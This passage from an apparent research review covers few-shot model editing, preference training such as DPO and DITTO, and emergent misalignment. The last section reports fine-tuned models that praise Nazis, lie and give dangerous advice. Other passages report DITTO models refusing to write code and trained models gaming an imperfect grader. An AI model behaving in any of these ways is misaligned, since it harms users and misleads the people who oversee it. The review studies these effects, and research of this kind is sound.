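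MEMIT did much better when the researchers marked which words in the example named the subject. In the largest Pythia model, its gain rose from 7.3 to 32.2 percentage points on the pronoun task and from 2.7 to 21.0 on capitals. The text alone doesn't indicate which words the new behavior should depend on, and marking the subject resolves part of that ambiguity. Marking the subject didn't help with stereotypes or grammar, where the change is harder to express as a fact about a subject.

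They also tried a Backpack, a different kind of model that stores 16 "sense vectors" for each token in its vocabulary, about 800,000 in all. It predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the text so far, and a separate network sets the weights according to context. Sense fine-tuning trains only about ten sense vectors per example, chosen because they get more weight in the example than in ordinary text. For "The sheriff said", it adjusts sense vectors for "sheriff" to make words like "her" more likely. The network that sets the weights stays frozen, so the model can still copy a pronoun that has already appeared.

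GPT-J has no sense vectors, so for that model they transferred the change from the Backpack. At each token, they computed

log p(new GPT-J) = log p(GPT-J) + β × [log p(edited Backpack) − log p(original Backpack)] + constant

where β sets the strength. The table gives the average gain in success rate over six tasks, in percentage points. The original success rates were 29.6 percent for the Backpack and 40.2 percent for GPT-J, which is 35 times larger.

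| Model | Allowed rise in loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 1 in 1,000 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Backpack | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Backpack | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-J | 1 in 1,000 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 (combined with Backpack) |
| GPT-J | 1 in 10,000 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 (combined with Backpack) |
| GPT-J | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 (combined with Backpack) |

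Full fine-tuning raised GPT-J's success rate by 11.5 points under the loosest cap but didn't raise it under the strictest. The examples were the same, so they contained enough information to improve the model, but full fine-tuning couldn't use it without disturbing the model's behavior on other text. Sense fine-tuning kept more of its gain because it changed only a few vectors tied to particular words, but under the strictest cap it raised the Backpack's success rate on pronouns only from 9.2 to 21.2 percent.

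These gains are small, but they show what one example could do when almost no side effects were allowed. Without such a limit, a large gain from one example is hard to interpret, because the edit may have achieved part of it by damaging the model's other behavior. The models were small and are now old, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current models.

### From facts to conduct

ROME needs a subject to edit, but a moral judgment doesn't have an obvious one. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) uses the action as the subject. For example, one edit replaces "accountability" with "self-incrimination" in "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability". The main dataset has 1,200 such edits, 300 for each of four ethical theories. Ripa and Davies ran the experiments in 2024, mostly on GPT-2 XL.

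| Method | Original sentence | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

ROME's formula ties the edit to the key for one phrase, so the edit has little effect when the action is reworded. "Cheating" and "committing academic dishonesty" mean much the same in an exam, but they produce different keys. LoRA didn't have this problem, perhaps because it wasn't tied to one phrase.

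The tests covered only rewordings, so they don't show whether a model that calls cheating "creativity" would judge a new case of cheating differently or help someone cheat. Judgments of neighboring actions hardly changed with any method, but Ripa and Davies consider their test of this too limited, so LoRA may still have learned to use the new word too widely.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether a single edit changes a model's behavior in other scenarios. Their benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets. In one, a student discussing a group project can either credit teammates or exaggerate their own contribution. Some edits change the action the model chooses, and others change its judgment of an action. The researchers measured how often the model gave the ethical answer across scenarios after a single edit. They report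 that one edit could shift this score substantially in either direction, and that ROME and a form of fine-tuning usually had a larger effect than putting the edit in the prompt.

If the effect is real, one example changed the model's behavior far beyond its own scenario. That would be surprising for ROME, because its edits should have little effect when the key is different. The questions' shared format might explain this by making their keys more alike. A harmful edit could also lower the score by confusing the model, since the datasets have balanced labels and a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50 percent. An increase after a benevolent edit is better evidence of a moral shift. Testing the edited model on harmless questions in the same format, such as which of two routes to take, would show whether the edit had changed its ethics or its way of answering.

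Huang and colleagues found almost no side effects from five edits to Llama 3 8B, but at least one of their tests looks unreliable. The unedited model scored 99.6 percent on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, when prompted to give only the number. La Cava and Tagarelli measured 72 percent for the newer Llama 3.1 8B on a condensed version of the same test.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to edit a model to match an individual expert's professional judgment. Nine experts had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers edited Llama 3.1 8B separately for each expert using AlphaEdit, a method related to MEMIT but designed to interfere less with the model's existing knowledge. They then tested whether each edited model gave new proposals the same scores as the expert did.

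The first edit raised average accuracy from 16.1 to 21.7 percent. Average accuracy peaked at 25.4 percent after six edits, then fluctuated with further edits. The choice of example mattered about as much as the number of examples. Ten examples, each tried alone, produced average gains of 2.5 to 8.0 points. Adding an expert's own description of their criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one.

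The edits improved scoring on new proposals, but the model may have learned only how generously the expert scores. Most of the improvement came on technical validity and market size, while accuracy on innovativeness never rose above 7 percent. A model that always gave the expert's most common score would be a useful comparison. In the main comparison, accuracy averaged over the nine experts was 29.4 percent for editing, 27.1 percent for putting a few examples in the prompt, and 33.3 percent for LoRA. The editing figure is higher than the average for any fixed number of edits, so the researchers may have picked the best number for each expert, which would favor editing.

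The experts were also inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores were the same, although the others had moved by one point. The reported shares are all multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been very small. If the figure is roughly right, even a perfect copy of an expert's earlier judgments would often fail to match that expert's later scores exactly.

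Weight edits can change behavior more strongly when they draw on more data. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) reduced Llama 2 7B's toxic output on one benchmark from 51.4 to 5.2 percent by adding one direction to 16,384 rows of its weights. They found that direction by training a classifier on a labeled dataset of toxic and harmless comments.

### Whether edits can generalize

Even for facts, researchers have generally found that edits don't carry over to questions that require reasoning. After an edit that changes the name of a company's chief executive, a model may give the new name but still give the old executive's birthplace when asked where the company's chief executive was born. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that this failure comes from how researchers have sought and tested generalization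 and isn't a fixed limit.

Their argument starts from the same problem as the three emails, which is that many different models fit the edit and the method's inductive bias determines which one it produces. ROME and MEMIT assume that a fact is stored under its subject, but this assumption fits both "give the new answer to this question" and "give the new answer whenever this subject comes up". After MEMIT edits, models preferred the new answer to the correct one on 70 to 75 percent of other questions about the same subject. Before editing, Llama 3.1 8B did so on 2 percent.

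Incidental settings can matter as much as the intended bias. Many methods take their learning rate of 0.5 for the step that finds the new vector from ROME and MEMIT. Ye and colleagues found that this rate produces vectors much longer than the model's normal ones. Lowering it to 0.01 reduced overfitting more than a published set of constraints designed to do so.

They propose leaving the generalization to the model. In the usual test, the model must complete a sentence like "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is" before it can work out who the father was. They instead asked edited models such questions in ordinary chat messages. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored how well the answers agreed with the edited fact, on a scale converted to 0–100.

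| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

After ROME edits, Qwen3.5 got full marks on 56.7 percent of answers and no marks on 24.2 percent. It worked through the steps in order in 81 percent of the correct answers. This suggests that the model usually either recalled the new fact and reasoned from it correctly or didn't use it.

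These results are good evidence against a fixed ceiling on how well single-example edits can change facts. ROME, a method from 2022, did much better when a newer model could reason in its answer, but its edits were no more precise than before. In the older completion test, the same edits made Qwen3.5 prefer the new answer on 67 percent of other questions about the subject. An edit that passes the reasoning test can therefore still fail on hard negatives like these, although the problem may be smaller in chat.

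It is less clear that this would work for conduct. Ye and colleagues tested only facts, which a model can state as a step in its reasoning and combine with other facts. An edited moral judgment might work the same way if the model recalled it while thinking about a new case. Researchers could test this by comparing edited models with and without written reasoning on Huang and colleagues' scenarios. A habit such as writing short emails seems less suited to the approach, because drafting an email is unlikely to prompt a model to recall a fact about how long it should be.

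## Preference training from a handful of demonstrations or comments

Preference training suits a habit such as writing short emails because it changes a model's weights so that it favors one kind of response over another. The usual methods need thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, according to *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024). Few people would label that many for their own use, so researchers either have the model generate most of the comparisons or use data from other users.

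### The DPO loss

Most preference training assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that people prefer response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). This is the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the same function as in BiPO. Older methods train a separate reward model to estimate the scores. DPO instead reads the score off the language model, as β times the log of how much more likely the response has become since training began. The loss for one pair is

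loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)) − log(p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x))])

Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy, the reference model. The margin, in square brackets, measures how far training has moved the preferred response ahead of the rejected one. It starts at zero, where the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The constant β sets how quickly the loss levels off as the margin grows. With β = 0.05, a margin of 60 lowers the loss to about 0.05 and shrinks the gradient to about a tenth of its initial size.

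The loss never reaches zero, so repeated training on the same few pairs keeps widening their margins. The model can widen a margin using any difference between the two responses, including a name that happens to appear only in the preferred one. With thousands of pairs, such a detail helps with one pair and not the others, but with seven pairs the model can memorize a detail for each. The margin can grow even if the preferred response becomes less likely. If its log-probability falls by 20 and the rejected response's falls by 80, the margin grows by 60.

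Collecting more pairs would prevent memorization, but DPO can also exaggerate what it learns. Stephan and colleagues worked out where it ends up if one source p⁺ writes all the preferred responses and the reference model writes all the rejected ones. In rearranged form, their result is

p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) × [p⁺(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]^(1/β)

Suppose a person signs 90 percent of emails with initials and the reference model uses them half the time. With β = 1, the trained model matches the person. With β = 0.5, it uses initials 99 percent of the time, and with β = 0.05, it practically always does. At low β, training therefore has to stop well before it converges.

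Repeating a small set of examples many times causes overfitting in ordinary fine-tuning too. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. After 40 passes over 2,830 examples, the loss was 0.03 on the training data and 0.77 on new questions. After eight passes over 283,000 examples, the two losses were 0.20 and 0.28.

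### DITTO: thousands of pairs from seven demonstrations

Shaikh and colleagues developed a method called DITTO that needs only demonstrations from the user and generates the rejected responses itself. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations, stopping before it memorizes them. A frozen copy of the result becomes the reference model.
2. Sample ten responses from the current model for each demonstration's prompt.
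3. Rank the texts for each prompt, with the demonstration above every sample and samples from later rounds above those from earlier rounds.
4. Train with DPO for ten updates on pairs drawn from this ranking, then go back to step 2.

Drawing ten samples for each of seven demonstrations in each of four rounds gives 7 × 10 × 4 = 280 pairs of a demonstration and a sample. Samples from different rounds can also be paired with each other. Four rounds give six combinations of an earlier and a later round, each with 10 × 10 possible pairs per prompt, for another 7 × 6 × 100 = 4,200 pairs.

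Most of those 4,200 pairs are never used. Training makes forty updates on about 24 pairs each, or about 960 comparisons, and only a tenth of these are between rounds. In nearly all the rest, the preferred response is a demonstration, so each demonstration appears about 120 times. The seven demonstrations remain the only evidence of what the person wants, and the extra pairs only show where the model's current writing differs from them.

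Ranking later samples above earlier ones assumes that the model improves each round, which Shaikh and colleagues can't guarantee. Performance dipped slightly in the second round, but the win rate after four rounds was 31.5 percent higher, in relative terms, than after one. It declined beyond six rounds, probably because of overfitting.

### How well DITTO worked

The main test used Mistral 7B and 20 authors, ten who had written emails and blog posts and ten who had written news articles. For each author, the researchers trained a model on seven texts. GPT-4 then compared outputs from different methods and picked the one that sounded more like the author. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote four emails and then chose between outputs for two new email tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

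| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the user | – | – | 46.9 |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| Mistral 7B, examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the examples | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

DITTO's average win rate over the 20 authors was 77 percent, though weak competitors in the comparison raise such rates. Its advantage over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant for emails and blogs. GPT-4 was an imperfect judge, since it could tell two human authors apart only 82 percent of the time.

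The user study was small, but it is better evidence because the people who wrote the demonstrations also did the judging. Each method took part in 128 comparisons. DITTO won 88 of its comparisons, and plain fine-tuning won 71 of its own. Many participants were PhD students familiar with prompting, yet the prompts they wrote did slightly worse than their examples.

One participant replaced GPT-4's polite draft about the film *Inception* with a slangy email about being baffled by *Tenet*. When asked for an email about a recipe, the model trained on that participant's demonstrations opened with "Hey friend!" and recommended a lentil bolognese. The informal tone carried over to a new topic, but the email was still to a friend. The study did not test similar requests where that tone would be wrong, such as a complaint to a landlord from someone who is informal only with friends.

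The change seems to have spread too far. Models trained with DITTO often refused to write programs, giving answers like "I have no idea how to write code," and their scores on a coding test fell. Switching off the LoRA update for unrelated requests restored the lost ability, but this requires another system to identify those requests.

### Which parts of DITTO mattered

On the emails and blogs, Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part of DITTO at a time.

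| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No pairs between rounds | 68.1% |
| No pairs with samples from earlier rounds | 63.6% |
| All samples generated before training | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

The 4,200 possible pairs between rounds matter very little. Fresh samples matter much more, probably because comparisons with them stop rewarding features the model has already learned. Once the model signs with initials, its new samples will too, so comparing them with the demonstration rewards other differences. Comparisons with samples generated before training would keep rewarding the initials.

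The DPO loss may explain why updating the reference model did so much harm. With a fixed reference, the margin gained in earlier rounds still counts, so the gradient weakens as the model moves away from its starting point. Replacing the reference with the current model resets the margin to zero and returns the gradient to its initial strength. Shaikh and colleagues also suspect overfitting.

Increasing the number of samples per demonstration from two to ten raised the win rate by 21 percent in relative terms. Adding demonstrations helped less. The win rate was 5 percent higher with two demonstrations than with one, 12 percent higher with three and 15 percent higher with seven. This pattern resembles the early plateau for examples in the prompt and is just as ambiguous.

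These are relative gains, measured with settings that the researchers had tuned on one author from each dataset. They tested only Mistral 7B, which is far behind current models. DITTO's lead over prompting could be smaller in a newer model, which would write better to begin with. It could also be larger, because instruction tuning may have made the newer model's defaults harder to override with examples in the prompt, as Sorensen and colleagues found for several newer models.

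### Demonstrations against labels

To compare demonstrations with preference labels, one DITTO author wrote four demonstrations and labeled 500 pairs of responses from Mistral 7B. DPO on those pairs did not bring the model close to the demonstrated style. DPO did better when the pairs came from a version already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 labels.

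This test involved one person, who had a stake in the result, but there is good reason to expect that result. If both responses in a pair sound like a chatbot, choosing between them gives the model little information about how the person writes. A demonstration can show a style that the model would almost never produce on its own. Labels should compare more favorably with demonstrations for qualities that vary among the model's own responses, such as length, and for people who can recognize a good answer but couldn't write one.

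### More pairs from the same prompts

Feng and Yang also built pairs from human texts and model samples, but DPO hardly improved their model's output. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. For DPO, they used Shakespeare's own continuation as the preferred response and one of the model's attempts as the rejected one. They scored each output from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shared with the original.

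| Pairs | Different prompts | Best score after DPO | Change from fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 41.94 | +0.19 |
| 65 | 65 | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 0 |

The two gains are too small to mean much. Scores from the fine-tuned model had a standard deviation of 0.28 when only the random sampling changed, and the researchers reported the best score from up to eight passes over the pairs. With 325 pairs, DPO never improved on the starting point.

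Feng and Yang attribute the third result to showing the same 65 prompts repeatedly with slightly different rejected continuations. This can't be the whole explanation, because DITTO used only seven prompts and improved as the number of samples per prompt increased. One difference is that Feng and Yang generated all their samples before DPO began, which also hurt DITTO. Another is that the loss they give has no reference model, so training with it makes large updates whenever the model assigns higher probability to its own lines than to Shakespeare's, which is probably most of the time.

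The score also measures style poorly, because a model could write a convincing sonnet that shares few words with the original. DITTO's judges, by contrast, only had to decide which text sounded more like the author. The study is therefore weak evidence against DPO on small datasets in general. It does show that adding pairs doesn't guarantee improvement, since 325 pairs did no better than 65 from the same prompts.

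### Comments in place of labels

Unlike a label, which only marks the better response, a comment can explain why it is better. If someone rejects a draft email as "too long, but keep the initials", that one comment settles two of the three features in the earlier example. The difficulty is turning the comment into something a model can train on.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) puts the feedback in the prompt during training. A 6-billion-parameter model learned to write summaries after labels ranging from "Horrible" to "Excellent", and at test time it was always given "Excellent". Trained on 19,000 prompts, it won half of its comparisons against a standard reinforcement learning method trained on 116,000. A similar method that used newly created tokens instead of words won only 36 percent. The words conveyed the same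 ranking as the tokens, so they probably helped because the model already associated "Excellent" with good writing.

The labels came from a reward model trained on human preferences, so the comparison leaves out a large amount of human data. Free-form comments from GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't work. The model trained on them won 51 percent of comparisons with the model it started from. One possible reason is that the comments rarely repeated, so the model had no clear equivalent of "Excellent" to follow at test time.

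In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) got much more out of free-form comments by using them to train a grader. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A stronger Claude Opus model stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce. The grader, a second copy of the model being trained, supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

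Training against an imperfect grader works for a while, but then the model starts producing responses that the grader scores highly and the expert would not approve of. Ye and Benton therefore alternated between training the model and updating the grader with the expert's comments on the model's latest work. They either added guidance based on the comments to the grader's prompt or fine-tuned the grader on the comments. To estimate the most improvement they could expect, they also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded responses. The table shows how much of the improvement from direct training each method recovered.

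| Model | Grader | Expert-graded responses, compared with the ceiling | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Not updated | – | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Guidance in the prompt | 50 times fewer | up to 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned, less data | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned, more data | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Not updated | – | 39% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Guidance in the prompt | 30 times fewer | up to 35% |
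| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuned | 10 times fewer | 100% |

These are large reductions, but the totals are still far more than a handful. Reaching Qwen's 35 percent took about 3,000 graded stories. Each set of written grading guidelines drew on only ten of them, but choosing among 20 candidate sets took 800. Each check on whether training had gone too far took another 100. The fine-tuned grader that used the fewest graded stories started with 3,000 and needed 1,500 more at each update.

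For Haiku, adding guidance to the prompt did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models gain less from explicit instructions on how to grade, though they tested only two models on two different tasks and ran each method once or twice.

The comments seem to have mattered. A grader trained only on the expert's scores stopped being useful within 200 training steps after each update, even with as many graded stories as the largest fine-tuning run. A grader trained on comments without the scores recovered about 80 percent of the improvement. However, the score-only grader had to produce a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Training a grader to reason in its own words and match only the expert's score would separate the effect of the comments from that of reasoning.

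### Comments that spread too far

Comments don't usually spell out where they apply. Someone who asks for Python code without explanations may still want an explanation of which C++ library to use. C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues built for single-sentence comments, tries to teach this boundary along with the behavior. GPT-4 writes the relevant prompts and the similar ones where the comment doesn't apply, and the model revises only its answers to the relevant ones. Training minimizes

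DPO loss on revised against original answers + λ₁ × (loss on original answers to unrelated prompts) + λ₂ × (loss on original answers to similar prompts)

The last two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, are ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers, which keeps those answers from changing. The table gives averages over 100 comments for Mistral 7B. The overall score is the average of the first number and one minus the second.

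| Method | Follows the comment where it applies | Changes answers elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, after reasoning about relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on revised against original answers | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
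| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

DPO alone did worst on both measures. Its loss covers only prompts where the comment applies, so nothing kept the model's answers to other prompts from changing. Adding the two fine-tuning terms cut the unwanted change by more than two-thirds and also made the model follow the comment better where it applied. A stricter version, which tried to preserve the full probability distribution over each next token, made the model much less responsive to the comment.

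One sentence of feedback yields about 2,880 relevant, similar and unrelated prompts, and the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing. The sentence gives little information about when the feedback applies, so GPT-4 has to infer the rest. If a user bans emojis in emails to their boss, GPT-4 determines whether the ban includes a group chat that the boss can read. The test prompts came from the same process, so C3PO's score measures how well the model learned GPT-4's interpretation of the feedback, which may differ from the user's.

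Stephan and colleagues combined comments by training a separate LoRA for each one and adding the two updates together. Across ten pairs of comments, the combined models followed both comments almost as well as the separate models followed one each.

### Learning from other users first

Another way to need only a few examples from a new user is to learn beforehand how users differ. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, trained a reward model that takes a user's past choices as input:

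score of response y = g(y, z), where z = h₂(average over the user's choices of h₁(preferred, rejected))

The functions g, h₁ and h₂ are small neural networks. Each training step picks a user and trains the networks to predict some of that user's choices from up to ten of their other choices. For a new user, the software computes the vector z without further training. The researchers also used a form of DPO to train a version in which such a vector adjusts the layers of a language model.

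Half of the simulated users always chose the more helpful response and half always chose the more honest one, and the data included only pairs on which the two types disagreed. The reward model did no better than chance when it had no choices from a new user, but after seeing ten, it predicted the user's other choices nearly as well as a reward model trained for that type alone.

Ten choices are enough here because the networks had already learned from 28,763 training pairs. Perez and his co-authors would call this "multi-distribution" learning. The new user's choices only had to identify one of two known types, which takes a single bit. Accuracy also improved with more choices when users could hold any mixture of the two values, but the networks had seen both values in training. This kind of training can't select a preference for something else, such as signing with initials.

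How much one choice reveals depends on the pair. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculate that an ideal learner who sees one choice will misidentify the user's type with probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

where ρ is the correlation between the helpfulness and honesty of responses. At ρ = −1, the two types always disagree and one choice settles the matter. At ρ = 0, the error is 25 percent, and at ρ = 0.7, it is 37 percent. In the last case, the types disagree on only about a quarter of pairs, so three random pairs have a 42 percent chance of revealing nothing about the user. One pair chosen to separate the types would be worth more than all three.

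Choosing informative examples is harder when the possible types are unknown. Ye and Benton requested comments on responses where either their grader's uncertainty was highest or its agreement with the expert was lowest. Neither method increased that agreement more than random selection did.

*FSPO* (2025) also learns from simulated preferences before receiving any examples from a new user. With four examples from that user, its win rates in two tests were 78.4 and 71.3 percent, compared with 66.6 and 61.9 percent for putting the same number of examples in the prompt. Using eight examples added only about two points, as one would expect if most of the learning had happened beforehand.

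### Reading a preference from activations

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs no other users, because it relies on judgments the model can already make. The researcher shows the model labeled examples of good and bad responses and averages the activations of its attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. A search then selects the heads most useful for the task. To score a new response, the method inserts the averages at those heads, prompts the model to say whether the response meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

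On RewardBench, a general test of choosing the better of two responses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 72.0 percent of the time without examples and 74.6 percent with eight in the prompt. The activation method reached 76.1 percent with 12 examples and 77.2 percent with 130, while LoRA reached 73.6 percent with 130. These counts are per category, and the test has four categories. The paper argues that the method works best for well-defined criteria such as safety, but this model's accuracy rose by only 2 points on safety, compared with 8 on reasoning.

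The largest improvement came on pairs in which GPT-4o mini had lengthened the incorrect answer. The model chose the correct answer in only 1.4 percent of these pairs without examples, and in 78.4 percent after 80 examples. But the incorrect answer was longer by design in both the examples and the test, so the method may have taught the model to prefer shorter answers rather than correct ones. Testing the model on pairs in which the correct answer is longer would show which it learned.

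## When narrow training examples change behavior broadly

Training on a few emails made some of DITTO's models refuse to write programs. Emergent misalignment is a more serious case of behavior spreading too far, because a model trained on one kind of bad answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning on thousands of examples, and later that year Dunefsky produced it with a steering vector fitted to one example.

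### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley and colleagues paired 6,000 requests for Python code with code that contained a security flaw. A typical request, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), was "Write a function that copies a file", and nothing in the data labeled the code as insecure. After training on these pairs, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

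*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned, even though the second used exactly the same responses as the main experiment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from the intention behind an example, which looks malicious when the user didn't ask for insecure code but not when a teacher requested it.

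The researchers measured the spread with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked those eight questions afterward because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is a better estimate of how far the behavior spread.

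Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. On the eight questions, 7.5 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2 percent after training on secure code. The effect varied widely by question. The average alignment score was about 30 points lower than the control's on the questions about a wish and ruling the world, but only 2 or 3 points lower on the questions about boredom and marriage trouble. The model still refused 98 percent of openly harmful requests, so the training hadn't simply removed its safeguards.

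Dubiński and colleagues trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the teaching control and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they added text about preparing materials for a class to the prompts, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned. The same text had almost no effect on a model trained on secure code. Giving the insecure code a legitimate purpose therefore narrowed the misalignment in GPT-4.1 but did not prevent it. GPT-4o barely showed this prompt-dependent misalignment.

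### Which models and data show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein then trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code. The models had 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each version completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard in both runs, while three others met it in one. Larger models tended to show larger effects (correlation 0.67), and the two that met the standard in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters.

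The figure of 2 in 12 applies to insecure code, which seems to be an unusually weak trigger. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned. Part of that result is less surprising because many of their test sentences were about harm and safety, subjects close to the training data. A drop in truthfulness, which occurred in 7 of the 12 models, is better evidence that the change spread beyond the subject of the training data.

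Other researchers also found that training on bad advice caused more misalignment than training on bad code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a coding version of the model trained on insecure code. The coding model also answered incoherently a third of the time, while the advice models did so less than 1 percent of the time.

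Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training GPT-4o on wrong answers produced broad misalignment whichever field the questions came from, while training on correct answers didn't. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than cartoonish ones. The researchers also produced misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini using reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received higher scores for bad ones. The effect therefore doesn't depend on copying the wording of bad answers written by someone else.

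Nearly all of these datasets came from language models, which could have left hidden traces in them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Fine-tuning itself apparently causes some of the misalignment, so a misalignment rate means little without a control model trained on good answers.

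The role of model size is unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* benchmarked eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. The most susceptible model had 14 billion. None was large enough to test Schreiber and Goldstein's threshold for insecure code. Their medical results are harder to reconcile with the benchmark, because those results had a 0.90 correlation with size. For implanted behaviors more generally, there is evidence that the number of samples needed can stay nearly constant as models grow.

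### Distinct examples and repeated passes

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training to see when the misalignment appeared. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the table gives the last saved copy that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. Each training step used 128 examples.

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Examples seen by then | Share of the coding task learned |
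|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B base | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90 percent of the coding skill. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because a difference that isn't significant can still be real. Schreiber and Goldstein also searched backward from the end of training for the first copy that passed, so a copy could count as safe because of a chance dip.

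Each model saw each of its 5,400 examples only once, although the word "overtrained" in their title suggests too many repetitions. The later steps added both new examples and more updates, so the experiment can't show which caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues had partly separated the two effects by training on fewer distinct examples for the same number of steps. Those models were less misaligned, which suggests that repeating a small set of examples is a poor substitute for variety.

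Repeating the training data still has some effect. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that constrains some of a model's internal features during training to prevent emergent misalignment. The method worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further passes.

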